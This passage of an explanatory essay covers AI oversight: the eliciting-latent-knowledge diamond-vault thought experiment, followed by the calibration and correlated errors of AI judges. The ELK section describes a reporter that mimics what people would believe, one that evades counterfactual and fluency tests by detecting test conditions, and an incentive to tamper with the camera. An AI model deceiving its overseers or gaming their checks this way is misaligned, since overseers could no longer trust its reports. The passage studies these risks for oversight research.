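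Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provides most of the benefit with less computation. A program could verify the answers to all the puzzles, and it is unclear whether a critique would help as much with an essay or a research plan.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In all these experiments, someone can identify the faults. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers faults that an AI system can detect but people cannot. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

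A plan can produce a good video without protecting the diamond. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The predictor must somehow represent the photograph to predict what the camera will then show. The information people need is therefore inside the system, but they can't see it in the video.

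The obvious solution is to train a reporter, an extra output connected to the predictor's internal workings, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People provide the correct answers for simple situations that they fully understand. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator finds out what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
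- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training data cannot favour the direct translator. If people label even one case wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistake.

Testing the reporter's calibration would not reveal the problem. The human simulator can be perfectly calibrated on every case people can check, yet it would still give the same answer for a safe diamond and a well-hidden theft, just as Model A gives ill and healthy patients the same probability. The vault adds a further danger because its system searches for plans that people will approve. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator would give this system an incentive to tamper with the camera. The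 share of approved plans that involve tampering could then grow while the reporter's answers stayed the same.

A counterfactual test seems like a natural remedy. If two situations produce identical videos but the diamond has been stolen in only one, the direct translator gives different answers and the human simulator gives the same answer. When the researchers' organisation offered prizes for solutions, some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

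The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would defeat this test. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video, so its answers vary but don't follow the truth. To rule it out, a tester would have to know the correct answer in each situation, which people don't know here.

Another proposal is to change how the predictor works and see whether the reporter still gives fluent answers. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspect translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese. An honest translator won't understand it, while a fake one will carry on as before. But a reporter could pass this test too, by checking whether the predictor is the usual one and giving muddled answers if it is not.

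These counterexamples show only that a training method could fail. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, and a real reporter might turn out to be a direct translator. The fact-checking experiment showed a milder version of the same problem, since two judges could identify a conflict that their verdicts omitted. Asking them a separate question often revealed it.

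### When the overseer needs accurate percentages

The case for calibration is strongest when a system applies a fixed rule to a judge's confidence. Many systems accept a cheap judge's verdict if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise escalate the case to a person or a stronger judge. Suppose an overseer wants to accept only verdicts with at least a 95% chance of being right. A judge rules on 1,000 outputs and is right about 97% of the 600 easy ones and 55% of the 400 hard ones.

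| Stated confidence on easy cases | Stated confidence on hard cases | Cases escalated | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 55% | 400 | 18 |
| 99% | 96% | 0 | 198 |

Both versions of the judge rank the cases in the same order, so they are equally useful to an overseer who always reviews the 400 least certain verdicts. A good ranking is enough for anyone who reviews a fixed number of verdicts, but an overseer who has to meet a fixed standard of accuracy also needs calibrated confidence. Calibrated reports also make it possible to estimate the total number of faults. The judge that reports 5% for every case can't show which outputs are faulty, but its reports correctly imply that about 50 are, which could be enough reason not to release them.

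Abstaining below a confidence threshold works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. Xu found that the panel of older judges was fairly well calibrated on claims with one-sided evidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07. But its average confidence was 90% when it wrongly ruled one way on conflicting evidence, compared with 93% when it was right about one-sided evidence. Requiring 90% confidence cut the wrong rulings from 28 to 16 out of 150, but it also cut the correct rulings on one-sided claims from 78 to 65 out of 100. The ECE didn't reflect the panel's overconfidence on conflicting evidence because it was calculated without those claims.

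Calibration also matters when an overseer combines several judges' verdicts. In the review example, an output has odds of 1 to 19 of being faulty before anyone judges it. A flag raises the odds to 2 to 3 (40%), so it has a likelihood ratio of 12.7. If a second, equally good judge makes its mistakes independently and flags the same output, the odds rise to 8.4 to 1 (89%). An overseer who treated both judges' 90% as accurate would calculate odds of more than 1,500 to 1.

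Assuming independence can do just as much damage. If the second judge repeats the first one's mistakes, its flag adds nothing and the chance of a fault is still 40%. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate across repeated votes. On a difficult set of comparisons, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46% to 48%.

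If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 90% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.7, the formula that Yang and colleagues use gives 80.5%, hardly better than one judge. Mixing judges from different model families also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

A majority vote can even discard the answer of the one judge that detected the problem. Xu examined 27 wrong rulings on conflicting evidence by a panel of three judges. In 13 of them, one judge had answered "conflicting" and the other two outvoted it. Having the panel answer "conflicting" whenever any judge did cut the wrong rulings from 28 to 15, but it also lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

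### Where the labels run out

With enough labelled cases, an overseer can improve both a judge's verdicts and its confidence estimates. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to a judge that estimates which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers from their own model family. The method uses records of people's choices, the judge's score, and a numerical summary of the two answers to learn where the judge's confidence is wrong.

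Across five datasets, the judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Its calibration error typically fell by 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Ordinary recalibration, which uses only the judge's score, left larger errors in every comparison. The method therefore partly repairs insensitivity, because it uses information about the answers that the judge had misused.

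The correction can't be better than the labels, which record which answer people preferred. If people can't see a flaw, the method learns to approve it. It may also leave errors uncorrected in groups that the labelled cases don't include. A model trained on the judge's scores may start producing new kinds of output, and the overseer would need new labels for those.

People who label outputs will discover overconfidence much sooner than insensitivity, even if they can recognise every fault. In the review example, they read all 100 flagged outputs and find 40 faults, so they learn at once that only 40% of the outputs flagged with 90% confidence are faulty. The other ten faults are among 900 outputs that nobody reads. Checking a random 100 of those would turn up about one fault on average, with a 31% chance of finding none.

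An overseer can work around this shortage by planting known faults, as Shah and colleagues did with the outdated standards, and counting how many the judge catches. This measures sensitivity directly and needs no further labels. But it covers only faults that people can create and recognise, which leaves out tampering that no one can see on camera.
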